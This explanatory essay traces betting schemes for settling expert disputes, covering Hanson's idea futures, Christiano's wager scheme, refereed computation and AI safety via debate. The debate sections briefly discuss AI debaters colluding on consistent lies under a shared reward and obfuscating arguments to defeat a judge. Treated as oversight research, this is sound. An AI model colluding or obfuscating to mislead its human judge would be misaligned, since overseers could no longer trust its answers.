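# Settling disagreements by wagers: betting schemes and their place in the origins of AI debate

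## How a judge with little time can rule on a dispute between experts

In a betting scheme for settling disagreements, two parties with opposite views each put something at risk so that a third party can decide between them without hearing the whole case. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave a simple example in *Of arguments and wagers* (2020), an essay he wrote in 2014. Alice thinks a higher minimum wage is a good use of money against poverty, and Bob disagrees. Both arguers want to convince Judy, the judge, who has far less time for the question and lacks much of the background.

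The same problem arises outside policy debates. In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011) put a weak computer in Judy's position. It hands a calculation to several powerful servers and has to find the right answer when their results differ. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) put a human in Judy's position and two AI systems in Alice's and Bob's. From the start, Christiano wanted people to be able to delegate decisions to very intelligent machines, and he was willing to waste the arguers' time to save the overseer's.

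Judy lacks both time and knowledge, and a scheme can help with one but not the other. Christiano starts with the easier case, in which Judy could follow the arguments if she listened for long enough, so a scheme only needs to save her time. In the harder case, she cannot weigh the main considerations at all. She may not know how economists estimate the effect of a wage law on employment, or why two studies of the same law disagree, and another afternoon of listening will not teach her. A scheme that only selects which disputes deserve a hearing does not give her that knowledge.

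People in Judy's position usually save time by trusting whoever has the better reputation or tells the better story. Robin Hanson thought this a poor method even among scientists. In *Could Gambling Save Science* (Hanson, 1990), he complained that academic institutions reward researchers for being popular and eloquent rather than right, and that the press covers scientific controversies by interviewing extremists on all sides. He asked readers to imagine peer reviewers deciding which products firms should manufacture, with nothing to lose if the products turned out to be useless. He proposed making people risk something on their claims. A stake is the money, points or deposit that an arguer loses if the ruling goes against them.

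### Odds, stakes and implied probability

Odds are the ratio between what the two sides of a bet put up. If Alice stakes $20 against Bob's $10 that Judy will agree with her, she is giving odds of 2:1. She gains $10 if she wins and loses $20 if she doesn't, so with a probability *p* of winning, her average gain is 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*) dollars, which is zero when *p* is 2/3. She should expect to gain $2.50 on average if she puts her chances at 3/4, and to lose $2 if she puts them at 3/5. Someone who gives odds of 2:1 and cares only about the money must therefore think she has at least a 2/3 chance of winning.

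A person who stakes *a* to win *b* breaks even on average if their chance of winning is *a*/(*a* + *b*), which is the probability the odds imply. Bob stakes $10 to win $20, so he breaks even at 1/3. He will want the bet if he thinks Alice's chance is below 2/3.

Christiano considers a case in which each of two arguers is willing to give 2:1 odds that they will win. These odds imply a 2/3 chance of winning for each arguer, which adds up to 4/3. Judy, the judge, can rule for only one of them, so at least one arguer is overestimating their chances.

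The formula also works for long shots. Hanson's example is Alfred Wegener, the meteorologist whose theory of continental drift his contemporaries dismissed as impossible. By offering to bet at 1-4, staking $1 to win $4, Wegener would have declared at least a 20% chance that later science would vindicate him. Traders in a market express such probabilities as prices. When a coupon that pays $10 if it rains on Monday sells for $3.20, Hanson reads the price as a temporary consensus that the chance of rain is 32%.

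Judy can learn little from the ratio unless the stake is large enough for Alice to care about losing it. Christiano remarks that Alice would probably risk ten cents to win one cent, whatever she believed, if it helped her persuade Judy. That bet implies a probability of 10/11, or about 91%, but it gives Judy almost no evidence of what Alice believes.

### Betting on an event and betting on a verdict

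In another of Hanson's examples, John bets Mary $5, at even odds, that it will rain next Monday. By Tuesday, both know who won. This is a bet on an event, so who gets paid depends on whether the event happens.

Some disputes between experts fit that form. Hanson quotes a challenge that chemical physicians made in about 1651 to the established physicians, who kept them from teaching in the schools. To settle which side had the better medicine, the two camps would divide several hundred poor patients by lot, treat half each, and count the funerals. Both sides would deposit 300 florins.

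It is hard to see what Alice and Bob could count to decide whether a minimum wage is cost-effective, and no event on a set date will settle it. People have to weigh studies against one another, and someone has to judge the result. Christiano's arguers therefore make a verdict bet, which is a bet on what Judy will believe after hearing them rather than on the facts about wages.

An honest person may offer different odds on the two kinds of bet. Suppose Alice is 90% sure she is right about the minimum wage. She thinks Judy, after a hearing, would accept her claim 70% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. Her chance of winning a bet on the verdict is then 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.65. She would give odds of up to 9:1 if some event could settle the question, but she should refuse to give even 2:1 on Judy's verdict. The 65% accurately reflects what she expects from Judy,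 but anyone who took it for her confidence in her own claim would badly underestimate that confidence.

Hanson's own bets on science fall between these cases. They are verdict bets in form, because a judging organisation eventually announces which answer has won, though even John and Mary might pay a meteorologist to say whether it rained. But the judges in the Wegener example might not sit for a century, and Hanson argues that opinion on most scientific questions converges with time, evidence and sincere study. If he is right, a bet on the distant verdict is close to a bet on the fact.

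### Zero-sum games, subclaims and narrowing

A bet between two people is a zero-sum game because whatever one player gains, the other loses. If Bob pays Alice $100, their combined wealth stays the same. A zero-sum game doesn't have to involve money. In the game that Irving and colleagues designed, each AI agent tries to maximise its probability of winning the judge's decision. Only one agent can win, so raising one agent's probability lowers the other's by the same amount.

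Opponents of gambling criticize it as zero-sum because money changes hands and nobody produces anything. Hanson replies that people who never placed a bet can learn from the prices. Judy also benefits from a zero-sum contest, because neither arguer gains by letting the other's mistake pass. Irving and colleagues considered making the game non-zero-sum by rewarding both agents whenever both behaved honestly. They decided against it because they had no definition of honesty to apply in advance, and because two agents with a shared reward could agree on lies that sounded consistent.

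Judy still has to understand the mistake when an arguer points it out. It helps that large claims rest on smaller ones. Alice's view of the minimum wage, for instance, depends on how many jobs an increase would eliminate and which households would receive the extra pay. Her answer to each question is a subclaim, an intermediate statement that the arguers can dispute separately. Narrowing means moving from a disputed claim to a disputed subclaim, then to a disputed part of that subclaim, and so on until the judge can check what is left.

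Christiano illustrates this with two experts who disagree about the number of trees in North America. They can compare their figures for Canada, the United States and Mexico, split up a country on which they differ, and continue until they are arguing about the trees on one hill. Judy, the judge, can settle that argument even though she knows nothing about forests.

A judge can save a great deal of time by following the dispute down a single line of argument. If every claim rests on three subclaims and the argument goes ten levels deep, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, statements at the bottom, but the judge needs only ten steps to reach the one in dispute.

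Narrowing a dispute can also spare the judge from learning the subject. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an example from programming. One AI system writes a large change to some software, and another objects that a particular function returns the wrong value. They trace the function and narrow their disagreement to a single call to a software library, then to which version of that library the live system uses. A human can look up the version number without understanding the rest of the code.

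### The proposals in order, and where they differ

On his web page *Idea Futures*, Hanson dates his proposal to the autumn of 1988. He wrote it up in 1990 for a conference on gambling in London, and the journal *Social Epistemology* published a version, *Could gambling save science*, in 1995. Computer scientists came to the idea of competing experts separately. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025) trace the idea of a weak verifier who questions two or more powerful provers, one of them honest, to work that Feige and others began in 1988. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum built a prototype for ordinary Windows programs in 2011. Christiano wrote his essay in 2014, but it first appeared on LessWrong in January 2020, after the debate paper came out in 2018. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues brought probabilities back into debate by having one debater assign them to the other's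 subclaims; a July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. The dates alone do not show that the later ideas came from the earlier ones. Irving and colleagues report that they found debate while trying to understand amplification, Christiano's proposal that a human answer a hard question by combining AI answers to easier ones.

Four positions come out of this history:

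- Hanson would have the public treat the going odds in a betting market as the best expert consensus on a disputed question.
- Christiano would have the arguers bet on what the judge will conclude, about the whole claim and about its subclaims, so that she hears only the disputes on which their odds stay far enough apart to pay for her time.
- In refereed computation, the servers' claims are compared until the referee reaches the first step on which they differ, and the referee checks that step; where the servers have put up deposits, a false claim costs money.
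- Irving and colleagues keep the contest and the narrowing, drop the wagers, and leave a human to decide which agent told her the most that was true and useful.

The schemes differ on whether betting odds can inform the judge. Hanson relies on the odds for the answer, and Christiano relies on them when the judge, Judy, does not hear the argument. The LessWrong user cousin_it objected to Christiano that the odds would depend heavily on which arguer was richer and so more willing to take risks. Christiano replied that it is enough for one arguer to be willing to risk as much as the judge's time is worth. The objection does not apply to refereed computation or the 2018 form of debate, since neither needs odds.

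Some disputes may not be reducible to one step. If two records of the same deterministic computation end differently, there must be a first point where they differ, and counts of trees can be added together. But the case for or against a minimum wage may rest on many weak studies, none decisive alone. Irving and colleagues say that zooming in on one consideration works perfectly when the evidence combines by something as simple as addition, but that it is unclear whether it works in general. Brown-Cohen and colleagues worry that an arguer could split an easy question into subclaims so hard that the opponent cannot find the false one, even when both know it exists.

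Finally, the proposals differ in how far anyone can trust the verdict. Persuasion has no effect on a computer that executes one step of a program, but a human judge may cling to what she already believed. Irving and colleagues call this belief bias, and they leave it to experiments to show whether people judge well enough. The verdict also depends on the arguers. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum guarantee the right answer only if at least one server is honest, and Christiano likewise claims only that his scheme works if one of the experts argues for the truth. As safeguards, Hanson proposes a group of knowledgeable, detached judges who are independent of one another, and a second market in which people can bet on whether the verdict will stand. This second market is judged later or at greater expense.

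## Robin Hanson's idea futures: taking market odds as the answer

In Hanson's scheme, a listener in Judy's position looks up a market price and takes it as the best available estimate of who is right, without hearing the case herself. People who have studied the question set that price by betting against one another, and a judge is available to decide the question if they never agree.

### Why a stake might reward being right

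Hanson's complaint that academia rewards popularity is partly about timing. Journals, funders and tenure committees decide before later evidence shows whether the work was right. Hanson concedes that people think better of a researcher whose unusual idea succeeds, but that is little help to someone who has already failed to get tenure. He makes an exception for the most experimental fields, where feedback is quick enough for a disliked researcher to earn a reputation for usually being right.

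He then reasons that a fairer system would give an academic little credit for a claim everyone already accepts, and more for a surprising one that others come to accept later. Academics must also lose credit when they are wrong, because otherwise ambitious people would back as many claims as they could. How much they can gain for each unit of reputation they risk should depend on how unusual their position is, and the total gain should also depend on how much they choose to stake.

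A winning bet pays more when the odds were against it. With the odds of continental drift at 20%, Wegener would have won $4 on a $1 bet, while a $1 bet on the majority side, at 80%, would have won 25 cents if the majority had been right.

The chemical physicians who repeatedly challenged the schools to a trial decided by counting funerals had reached a similar conclusion as outsiders. The trial would have shown whose patients died even without deposits, but the deposits gave the established physicians something to lose by accepting and made a refusal look like doubt. Hanson presents his proposal as a revival of theirs.

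Hanson also gives the modern case of Piers Corbyn, a London astrophysicist who could not interest academic meteorologists in his theory of long-term weather cycles. So from June 1988 Corbyn bet on the weather against the bookmaker William Hill, which used odds from the British weather service. According to Hanson, Corbyn made 25 bets a month over six months, won 80% of them, and earned an average return of more than 90% per bet. Hanson puts the probability of doing so well by luck between one in 200 and one in 10²⁰. The range is wide because wins are much weaker evidence if bets on the same month's weather are correlated. Even a one in 200 chance seems low enough to justify considering his theory, but the weather service would not make even a token bet against him.

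Hanson uses continental drift to show what he thinks a market would add. Wegener published his theory in 1915 and died an intellectual outcast in 1930, and geologists took the theory seriously only from the 1960s. Hanson suspects that some of Wegener's colleagues found it plausible but kept quiet to protect their careers. He imagines that Wegener had opened a market on the theory, which an official body of geologists would judge a century later. If Wegener's opponents had left the price at 20%, they would have had to explain why nobody was funding research with a one-in-five chance of overturning their subject. To push the price down, they would have had to bet enough against the theory, and colleagues who privately agreed with Wegener could then have bet on it cheaply. Wegener or his children could have sold their bets at a profit as the evidence came in.

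This history is invented, and the price might instead have stayed near 2% for forty years if few people had had new evidence to trade on. Even then, Wegener would have had a public number to point to and a way to profit from being right, neither of which his colleagues gave him.

### How the coupons work

The bets are made with coupons. A bank sells a pair of them for $10. One pays $10 if it rains on Monday, and the other pays $10 if it doesn't. Exactly one coupon will pay, so the bank takes no risk, and it can offer interest while it holds the money. Mary, who expects a dry day, buys the pair and sells the rain coupon to John for $5. They have made an even bet, and John can sell his coupon to someone else on Sunday if he changes his mind.

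Hanson calls such coupons contingent assets, because their value depends on whether a claim is true. A bank can split almost anything this way. In a 1992 article for the magazine *Extropy*, Hanson splits a share of General Motors into "one share if A" and "one share if not A", so that the stake stays invested during a long dispute.

The price settles near a probability because people can profit when it doesn't. A trader who thinks rain has an even chance values the rain coupon at $5. If it sells for $3.20, she buys, which raises the price. Trading stops at the market-clearing odds, where nobody wants to bet more on either side. The prices of the two coupons must also add up to $10. If someone can buy both for $9.50, he can sell the pair back to the bank and make 50 cents without knowing anything about the weather.

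A funder who wants an answer to a question can subsidise the betting by paying for an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy or sell coupons and sets its price according to how many it holds. The program loses money to traders who move the price towards the eventual verdict, so the subsidy goes to people who bring information.

In Hanson's example, a foundation spends millions on markets about the mass of the neutrino. A laboratory sees odds of 5% that the mass exceeds a certain value and spends about $300,000 on a three-year experiment. By the end, the market odds are 4%, but the laboratory's result puts the chance at 0.1% or less. The laboratory quietly bets against a high mass, which pushes the odds down to 2.5%, and then publishes. When the odds fall to 0.7%, it begins selling its bets, and it makes $400,000. The foundation has chosen the question but not who works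 on it. Its markets also give the laboratory a reason to keep its result secret until it has placed its bets.

### Paying the judge, and avoiding her

The judge's fee comes out of the stakes. On the judging date, the banks reduce the value of every coupon by some percentage, up to a limit fixed in advance. Traders can avoid this loss by leaving the market before that date.

Suppose the fee is 10% and everyone is 98% sure that claim A is true. If two traders hold opposite coupons until the verdict, the pair will be worth $9. The holder of "$10 if A" can expect 98% of that, or $8.82, and the other can expect 18 cents. If either sells to the other before the judging date, the buyer can return the complete pair to the bank for $10. The two traders then have an extra dollar to share, and the judge has one fewer pair to rule on.

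Hanson illustrates this with a fictional graduate student, Pat, who has an unfashionable idea about neutrinos in 1992. Pat opens a market with $200 for the market maker. The odds start at 30%, drift down to about 15%, and fall as low as 1% after a professor publishes a supposed refutation. Then someone finds a mistake in the refutation, experiments begin, and by 2008 the odds are 98%. The remaining traders sell before the judging date in 2013, so the judges never have to rule. Pat still can't get an academic job, but he has made $700,000 on an investment of $20,000.

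Small markets cannot pay a judge this way. John and Mary have only $10 between them, so a 10% limit allows $1 for the meteorologist, who charges $5. Hanson's solution is an audit lottery. The $10 goes into a gamble with a one-in-five chance of paying $50. If the gamble succeeds, the coupons together are worth $50, the meteorologist takes her 10%, and the winner of the bet gets $45. If it fails, both coupons are worthless and nobody needs a judge.

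The 1992 article gives the general rule. Let *C* be the total value of the coupons, *f* the maximum fraction of that value that can go to judging, and *F* the judge's fee. If *fC* is less than *F*, the market is entered in a lottery with a probability *fC*/*F* of winning, and a win multiplies the value of the coupons by *F*/(*fC*). With *C* = $10, *f* = 0.1 and *F* = $5, the probability is 1/5 and the multiplier is 5.

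On average, the lottery costs John and Mary nothing beyond the 10%. The holder of the correct coupon has a one-in-five chance of $45, worth $9 on average. He would have received the same amount from a judge who charged $1, so he has the same reason to bet on what he believes. But a judge would have to hear only about twenty of every hundred disputes of this size. This calculation assumes fair odds, and whoever takes the other side of the gamble will probably want a margin. Traders who dislike the added risk can insure themselves by paying into a pot that pays out when the market loses the lottery.

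The method saves the judge time, but she hears a random selection of cases, so she may rule on a trivial dispute and miss one where her opinion would have mattered. In Christiano's scheme, whether she hears a case depends on how far apart the arguers' odds remain.

Expensive judges also force bettors to accept long odds. A panel that charges $5,000 to settle a $10 bet would require a one-in-5,000 chance of turning the $10 into $50,000. Hanson admits that most people would rather have a one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousand dollars than a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion. They can reduce their stakes to keep the possible winnings in proportion to their wealth, but eventually the bet becomes too small to be worth making.

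### Checking the verdict, the wording and the evidence

Traders also need a reason to trust the judge. They can choose among markets on the same claim with different judges, and a lasting price difference between two such markets would suggest that traders expect one judge to be biased. Hanson calls the second market, on whether a verdict will stand, an appeals market. The judge has to bet in it too, because after the first verdict part of her fee goes towards buying appeals coupons on the side she favoured.

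Suppose the judge rules for A when the appeals market gives it a 60% chance. Her purchases push the price up. Traders who think she got it wrong sell to her, and the price falls back. She is left with coupons that will pay only if the later judges agree with her. She can sell them at once, but only at a loss. A careless or corrupt judge therefore gives up part of her fee, though the amount may be small next to a bribe.

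Even an honest judge might be unable to rule on a badly worded claim. Hanson would let people start betting on a rough version and improve it later through a clarification lottery. Once the market reaches a certain age or size, this lottery raises money the way an audit lottery does, and the judges replace the hasty wording with a more careful one. He doesn't explain how to treat a trader who bet on the old wording and would not have bet on the new.

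Hanson also suggests betting on whether a piece of evidence is relevant. A jury could agree to consider any evidence whose market odds of being relevant are above some threshold. This would save time within a single case by letting the jury skip material that informed people expect to make no difference. Hanson gives the idea only two sentences and does not say who would rule on relevance. If a group had to read all the evidence to settle those bets, it would save no time.

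### Whether disagreements converge

This depends on the judges eventually reaching an answer that the losers could have come to accept. Hanson begins his case for convergence with how people already behave. People who follow an expert's advice assume they would believe the same thing if they had studied what the expert studied, and juries usually reach unanimous verdicts on complicated questions.

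Hanson also appeals to decision theory. Two ideal reasoners may start with very different beliefs about whether a particular possible world is the real one. If neither is completely certain and both keep seeing the same relevant evidence, their beliefs will approach each other in the long run. Real people run out of evidence and time, and Hanson acknowledges that the theory does not adequately account for the effort of working out what evidence implies.

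Hanson acknowledged that although most questions scientists regard as settled were once controversial, it doesn't follow that most old controversies ended in agreement. Some may have disappeared because people stopped using the concepts involved. He wanted historians to take a random sample of scientific questions from several centuries ago and find out what happened to them.

Hanson notes that people often come to agree faster than decision theory can justify, which weakens the evidence about juries. If jurors agree because they dislike holding out against the group, their unanimity doesn't show that further study would lead everyone to the same view. A market could still pay out once they agreed, so a trader might profit by predicting their conformity.

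Hanson leaves aside whether the opinion people would reach after unlimited study is the truth, but he thinks it is hard to find a better estimate to base rewards on. He expects the method to work best on questions close to direct observation. A bond angle in a new molecule should be easy to settle. Questions about religion, morals, the nature of consciousness or what someone ate for breakfast ten years ago are harder. Part of Alice and Bob's dispute is also hard to settle, because they could agree on every effect of a higher minimum wage and still differ over whether helping one group of poor households justifies harming another.

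### Objections from vagueness, time and money

The 1990 paper answers more than thirty objections. When *Social Epistemology* published its version in 1995, three professors responded in the same issue and Hanson replied to them, according to his bibliography, *Idea Futures Publications*. The bibliography also lists similar proposals by other people, including W. Hofstee, who described empirical research as a series of bets in 1984 but had published a note in 1981 titled "Do not take the betting model literally".

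For claims too vague to settle, Hanson would add "this question too vague to judge" to the list of possible answers. Traders could then bet on the other answers, with the bets counting only if the judges choose one of them. He sees that this fails when nobody can tell whether opinion will ever converge, and setting a deadline creates other problems. He would also pay people who write claims a royalty on the trade in them, so that they compete to write clear ones. But a claim precise enough to judge may no longer be the one people care about. "A $1 increase in this state will raise more households above the poverty line than it pushes below" is easier to settle than Alice's claim, but Bob could accept it and still think the policy a poor use of money.

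Hanson points out that people can bet on slow questions without waiting for them to be settled, because they can sell their bets at any time. In the same way, fifty-year-olds buy forty-year bonds without expecting to live to ninety. He estimates that the price of a bet on a question that takes ten years to settle would move by about 1.5% a day, as share prices do, so it should attract a similar mix of traders.

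He concedes that questions that take much longer to settle are less attractive to bet on, and his example of Wegener shows how much less. Someone certain that the continents move, who buys at 20% and waits a century for the verdict, multiplies her stake by five, or about 1.6% a year on top of whatever the underlying investment earns. If the rest of the market comes to agree with her after fifty years, she makes about 3.3% a year. She might reasonably put her money elsewhere, and a rich opponent could try to hold the price down until she gave up.

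Hanson responds to worries about wealth by arguing that traders must risk losing whatever influence they buy. In another of his stories, a food company wants to suppress evidence that peanut butter is deadly. It could bet against the evidence, but every dollar it spends makes the opposite bet more profitable, and its own employees might take that bet anonymously. The company gives up and starts researching safer peanut butter.

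The end of Pat's story raises a problem for this argument. When the odds on his idea stand at 15%, a senator asks why no laboratory is testing it. Federal agencies pressure Pat's university, which quietly bets some of its overhead money against him. The odds fall to 2% and the senator drops the matter. Speculators notice the extra money and hire students to check the physics, but the odds take years to recover. The university eventually loses its bets, but they lowered the odds while the senator was paying attention, which was their purpose. A correction that takes years may come too late for someone who takes the current odds as her answer.

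Anti-gambling laws prevented a proper test with real money. In June 1996, Hanson reported that more than 1,500 people were using play money to bet on over 200 questions at the Foresight Exchange, a website based on his idea. He thought its odds were often too optimistic and that real money would improve them. *Idea Futures Publications* records that by 2000 he wanted governments to rely on such markets too. Elected representatives would define and measure national welfare, and speculators would bet on which policies would raise it.

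### A bet as an argument

Hanson also thinks a bet can persuade without a market. In July 2013 he joined Bryan Caplan, Tyler Cowen and other economists in an argument on their blogs about whether intellectuals should bet on their opinions. In *Why Do Bets Look Bad?* he restates his position that a bet can serve much the same purpose as an argument that gives reasons. Other things being equal, people who believe a claim more strongly are willing to bet more on it, so a listener who sees someone offer a large bet learns something about that person's confidence and may reasonably change her own mind.

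Caplan goes further in *The Silence of the Bets* (2013). He calls bets a very good way to discover what people really think and who is right. He also expects a norm of betting to silence people who exaggerate, making serious thinkers easier to find. Cowen suspects that people who favor betting simply enjoy seeing others get their comeuppance, which Caplan denies.

Caplan's two discoveries need different evidence. If Alice offers Bob $1,000, Judy learns that Alice is probably sincere. She learns who is right only if she already has reason to think that Alice is usually right when she is confident, such as a long record of winning. If Bob accepts, Judy knows that both are confident, but still doesn't know which studies either of them relies on. Even a poor argument would give her something to check. The size of the stake is also hard to interpret. One of Caplan's readers doubted that $1,000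 from a highly paid academic was serious.

People may have sensible reasons to avoid such offers. Hanson says that a bet can seem hostile, impulsive or greedy in conversation, and that it favours whoever has more money. Arguments are easier to offer, so they show less sincerity, but they also let people disagree without declaring a contest. He adds that he should have considered this much earlier, and suspects that he analysed bets too little because he had spent years advocating them.

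### What a price leaves out

A coupon's price is for the claim as a whole. Suppose "$1 if A" sells for 60 cents. Alice, who gives A an 80% chance, buys coupons until she has so much at risk that another one is worth only 60 cents to her. Bob, who gives it 40%, bets against A until he also values another coupon at 60 cents. Hanson observes that an outsider who could offer them new trades, but couldn't see what they already held, couldn't tell that they disagreed. He takes this as a reason to call the price a consensus. But Judy may want to know whether they disagree about lost jobs or about which households gain, and she can't tell from the price that they disagree at all.

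Conditional bets recover some of this detail. Let B be the claim that a higher minimum wage eliminates many jobs, and let A be the claim that it leaves poor households worse off. Under the rule in Hanson's 1992 article, a trader who thinks A has a 70% chance if B is true can pay 70 cents for two coupons, "70 cents if not B" and "$1 if both A and B". If B is false, she gets her money back. If B is true, she gains 30 cents if A is also true and loses 70 cents if it isn't. She can therefore bet on the link between the claims without taking a view on B.

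Several such bets tie prices together. If A is priced at 70% given that B is true and 20% given that B is false, and B is priced at 40%, then A should be priced at 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 40%. A trader who finds A at 50% can profit by correcting it. Judy can also see how much the jobs question matters, since a rise of ten percentage points in B should raise A by five. Hanson imagined specialists, each knowing about a few links, maintaining a large network of questions in this way.

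Someone still has to think of B, write it down and attract people to bet on it. Hanson hoped that "argue lotteries" would encourage this. They work like audit lotteries but without a judge. They concentrate the money in fewer markets, where people would have more reason to argue and to open new markets on the points they raise. But no rule requires Alice and Bob to say which part of the claim they disagree about, or requires the judge to consider that part first. If they still disagree about A on the judging date, the judge has to rule on all of A.

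## Paul Christiano's 2014 scheme: betting on what the judge will conclude

Like Hanson, Christiano begins with a bet on a whole claim. He then lets Alice and Bob bet on the parts of the case as they argue.

### One bet on the whole claim

The simplest version is an even bet. Judy asks Alice and Bob to agree that whoever fails to persuade her will pay the other $100. If either refuses, she can call the matter settled without hearing the argument. If both accept, she hears them out and decides who won.

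Christiano doesn't say who wins when only Bob refuses the bet, but presumably Alice does, since Bob seems to give himself less than an even chance. Judy can't tell how much less, because Bob would refuse whether he put his chances at 45% or 1%. She might want to hear a case that has a 45% chance of convincing her, so it helps her to know the odds at which Alice and Bob would each bet.

Judy can find out by offering a prize *S* to the winner and asking what each arguer would pay to compete for it. Alice offers a fraction *p* of the prize and Bob a fraction *q*. Judy collects *pS* + *qS* and pays out *S*, so she keeps (*p* + *q* − 1)*S*. She keeps the same amount whoever wins, so she has no financial reason to prefer either side.

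If both arguers give odds of 2:1, *p* and *q* are each 2/3 and Judy's profit is a third of the prize. With a prize of $30, each arguer pays $20 and Judy keeps $10. Traders call this kind of guaranteed profit arbitrage.

Ten dollars may not be enough to pay Judy for listening, so she keeps raising the stakes. Alice and Bob may become more cautious until *p* + *q* is close to 1, in which case the market has cleared and Judy can use the odds without hearing the case. Otherwise, the gap between their odds persists until the profit covers her time, and she takes both bets and hears the arguments.

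Christiano gives no figures for this, but suppose a hearing would take $50 worth of Judy's time. The prize then has to be $50 divided by *p* + *q* − 1. When Alice and Bob each think they have a 60% chance, the prize is $250. Each pays $150, the winner ends up $100 ahead, and Judy keeps $50. The table shows how these amounts change with the arguers' confidence.

| Each arguer's offer, as a share of the prize | Prize needed to pay Judy $50 | Each arguer pays | Winner's net gain |
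|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $62.50 | $56.25 | $6.25 |
| 60% | $250 | $150 | $100 |
| 52% | $1,250 | $650 | $600 |

The smaller the disagreement, the larger the stakes needed to pay for a hearing. Two people who each put their chances at 52% will probably lower their offers rather than risk $650 on the difference, and Judy will conclude that the case could go either way. But if they were willing to stake any amount, even the slightest disagreement would eventually pay for a hearing, so the outcome depends partly on how much risk the arguers will tolerate.

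Raising the stakes also makes it more expensive to bid high just to look confident. Suppose Alice thinks she has a 50% chance, but looking more confident is worth $5 to her. If she offers a fraction *p* of the prize *S*, she expects to lose (*p* − 0.5)*S*, so she can afford to offer 60% of a $50 prize but only 52% of a $250 prize. This works less well if Alice cares a great deal about Judy's opinion. If looking confident were worth $1,000 to her, a $250 prize would hardly deter her from overbidding.

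When the market clears, nobody wins the prize, because Judy never rules. An exaggerated offer therefore costs Alice nothing unless Bob responds. Suppose Alice offers 70% when her real chance is 50%. If Bob offers only 30%, Judy will believe the 70%. If he offers 50%, the gap is 20% and Judy can hear the case with a prize of $250. Alice pays $175 for an even chance at the prize, which is worth $125 on average, so she expects to lose $50. Bob, who hasn't exaggerated, pays $125 and expects to break even, so Alice bears the whole cost of the hearing.

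The same division holds in general. If Alice's real chance is *r*, her average loss is (*p* − *r*)*S* and Bob's is (*q* − (1 − *r*))*S*. The two losses add up to Judy's fee. When both arguers offer 60% and their real chances are even, each loses $25 on average.

### Betting on the parts of an argument

Christiano writes that a bet on the whole claim saves "some time (at best)", but he expects much more from bets on its parts. During the argument, Alice might give Judy a short report on what to conclude from a study of wages (study Z). Bob might reply that the analysis is so bad that Judy should ignore the study. Anyone can make such a claim at any time, and an opponent can offer a counterclaim that he thinks represents the evidence better. Alice and Bob then bet on which version Judy would prefer.

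Each of these bets ends the same way as a bet on the whole claim. Suppose again that a hearing costs $50. On study Z, Alice offers 75% and Bob 27%. Together, their offers exceed 100% by only 2%, so it would take a prize of $2,500 to pay Judy, with Alice putting in $1,875 and Bob $675. If they won't bet that much, Judy learns that there is about a 74% chance she would prefer Alice's version, and the argument moves on. On the question of which households would receive the extra pay, Alice offers 80% and Bob 70%, so a prize of $100 is enough. Alice pays $80, Bob pays $70, and Judy keeps $50 and hears the dispute.

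Judy decides which of the two versions is the more helpful summary for the original argument. Often this depends on a fact on which Alice and Bob disagree, but both versions can also be true. Alice might say that study Z found no clear evidence of job losses, and Bob might say that it covered too few workers to detect the losses he predicts. Judy can accept both and still find Bob's more useful. Christiano would even let the arguers dispute which wording captures the nuances of the situation.

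Christiano adds that Judy may use any facts she has learned during the argument, but must interpret a claim as she would have at the beginning. His example is the claim that the ellipsoid algorithm, a method for solving certain optimisation problems, is efficient. Computer scientists often call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Bob can't win by explaining this usage unless Judy would have understood the word that way from the start.

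The rule matters because Judy will use the ruling in a larger argument. An economist may call an effect on employment significant because it is unlikely to be due to chance, while Judy takes the word to mean large. Without the rule, Bob could win by showing that a small effect is statistically significant, then let Judy treat it as large in the rest of the argument.

By the end, Judy has her own rulings on some intermediate statements and the odds of how she would have ruled on others. Christiano says that she can use the odds to help settle the original argument, but he gives no formula for combining them, so she still has to decide what the statements together imply.

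A statement about study Z may itself be too technical for Judy. For instance, the arguers might disagree about whether the researchers compared the right groups of workers, and she may not know how to choose a comparison group. The arguers can then bet on smaller claims about the comparison, and then on still smaller ones. The scheme tries to deal with Judy's lack of knowledge this way, as well as her lack of time. It can succeed only if the arguers find claims that she can judge and that bear on the larger question.

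In a comment on the essay, the LessWrong user lionhearted suggested opening these bets to more people. Participants would list their premises and evidence, and put numbers on their confidence in each fact and on how strongly one thing affects another. Anyone who disagreed with one of the numbers could bet on it, so the scheme would not need two opponents who disagreed about the whole claim. This would bring it closer to Hanson's conditional bets.

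### Paying in minutes instead of dollars

For a long argument with many bets, Christiano would replace dollars with attention points, each worth perhaps one minute of Judy's time. She decides how many minutes she is willing to spend on the issue and hands out that many points. She hears a dispute if it will earn her more points than the minutes it takes. An arguer who runs out of points can't make more claims or use more of her time.

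The formula for Judy's profit stays the same. If Alice and Bob each offer 60% on a dispute that would take half an hour, the prize has to be at least 150 points. With a prize of 150, each pays 90, the winner receives 150, and Judy keeps 30. Every hearing takes at least one point per minute from Alice and Bob combined, so if Judy hands out 400 points, she will spend at most 400 minutes on hearings, provided she correctly estimates how long each one will take.

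Points also help when the people who would back the better answer can't afford to pay for Judy's time. In reply to a comment about wealth and risk, Christiano wrote that such people are stuck unless Judy is willing to risk her own attention. She takes that risk when she gives them points as a budget of minutes, because she loses the time if they waste them.

Christiano says that points solve some of the problems with dollars and introduce new ones, but he doesn't say which. One likely problem is that points, unlike dollars, are worthless once the argument is over. If Alice has 100 points left when she reaches the last dispute, she has no reason to save them, so she may bet them all at odds she doesn't believe.

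Christiano also limits the size of each bet so that luck doesn't have too much influence on who runs out of points. If there are *N* comparable claims to bet on, the stake on each should be no more than 1/√*N* of the total pool of points.

The square root comes from how the results of independent bets add up. When someone makes *N* independent, fair, even-money bets of *s* points each, the standard deviation of the total result, which measures its typical distance from the average, is *s*√*N*. Christiano gives no example, so suppose Alice has 400 points and makes 100 such bets. His limit allows her to stake a tenth of the pool, or 40 points, on each. She stakes 4,000 points in all, and the standard deviation is 40 × 10, or 400 points. She could therefore lose all her points in an ordinary run of bad luck.

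| Stake on each of 100 bets | Total staked | Standard deviation | Chance of losing all 400 points along the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 points | 4,000 points | 400 points | about 32% |
| 20 points | 2,000 points | 200 points | about 5% |
| 10 points | 1,000 points | 100 points | less than 0.01% |

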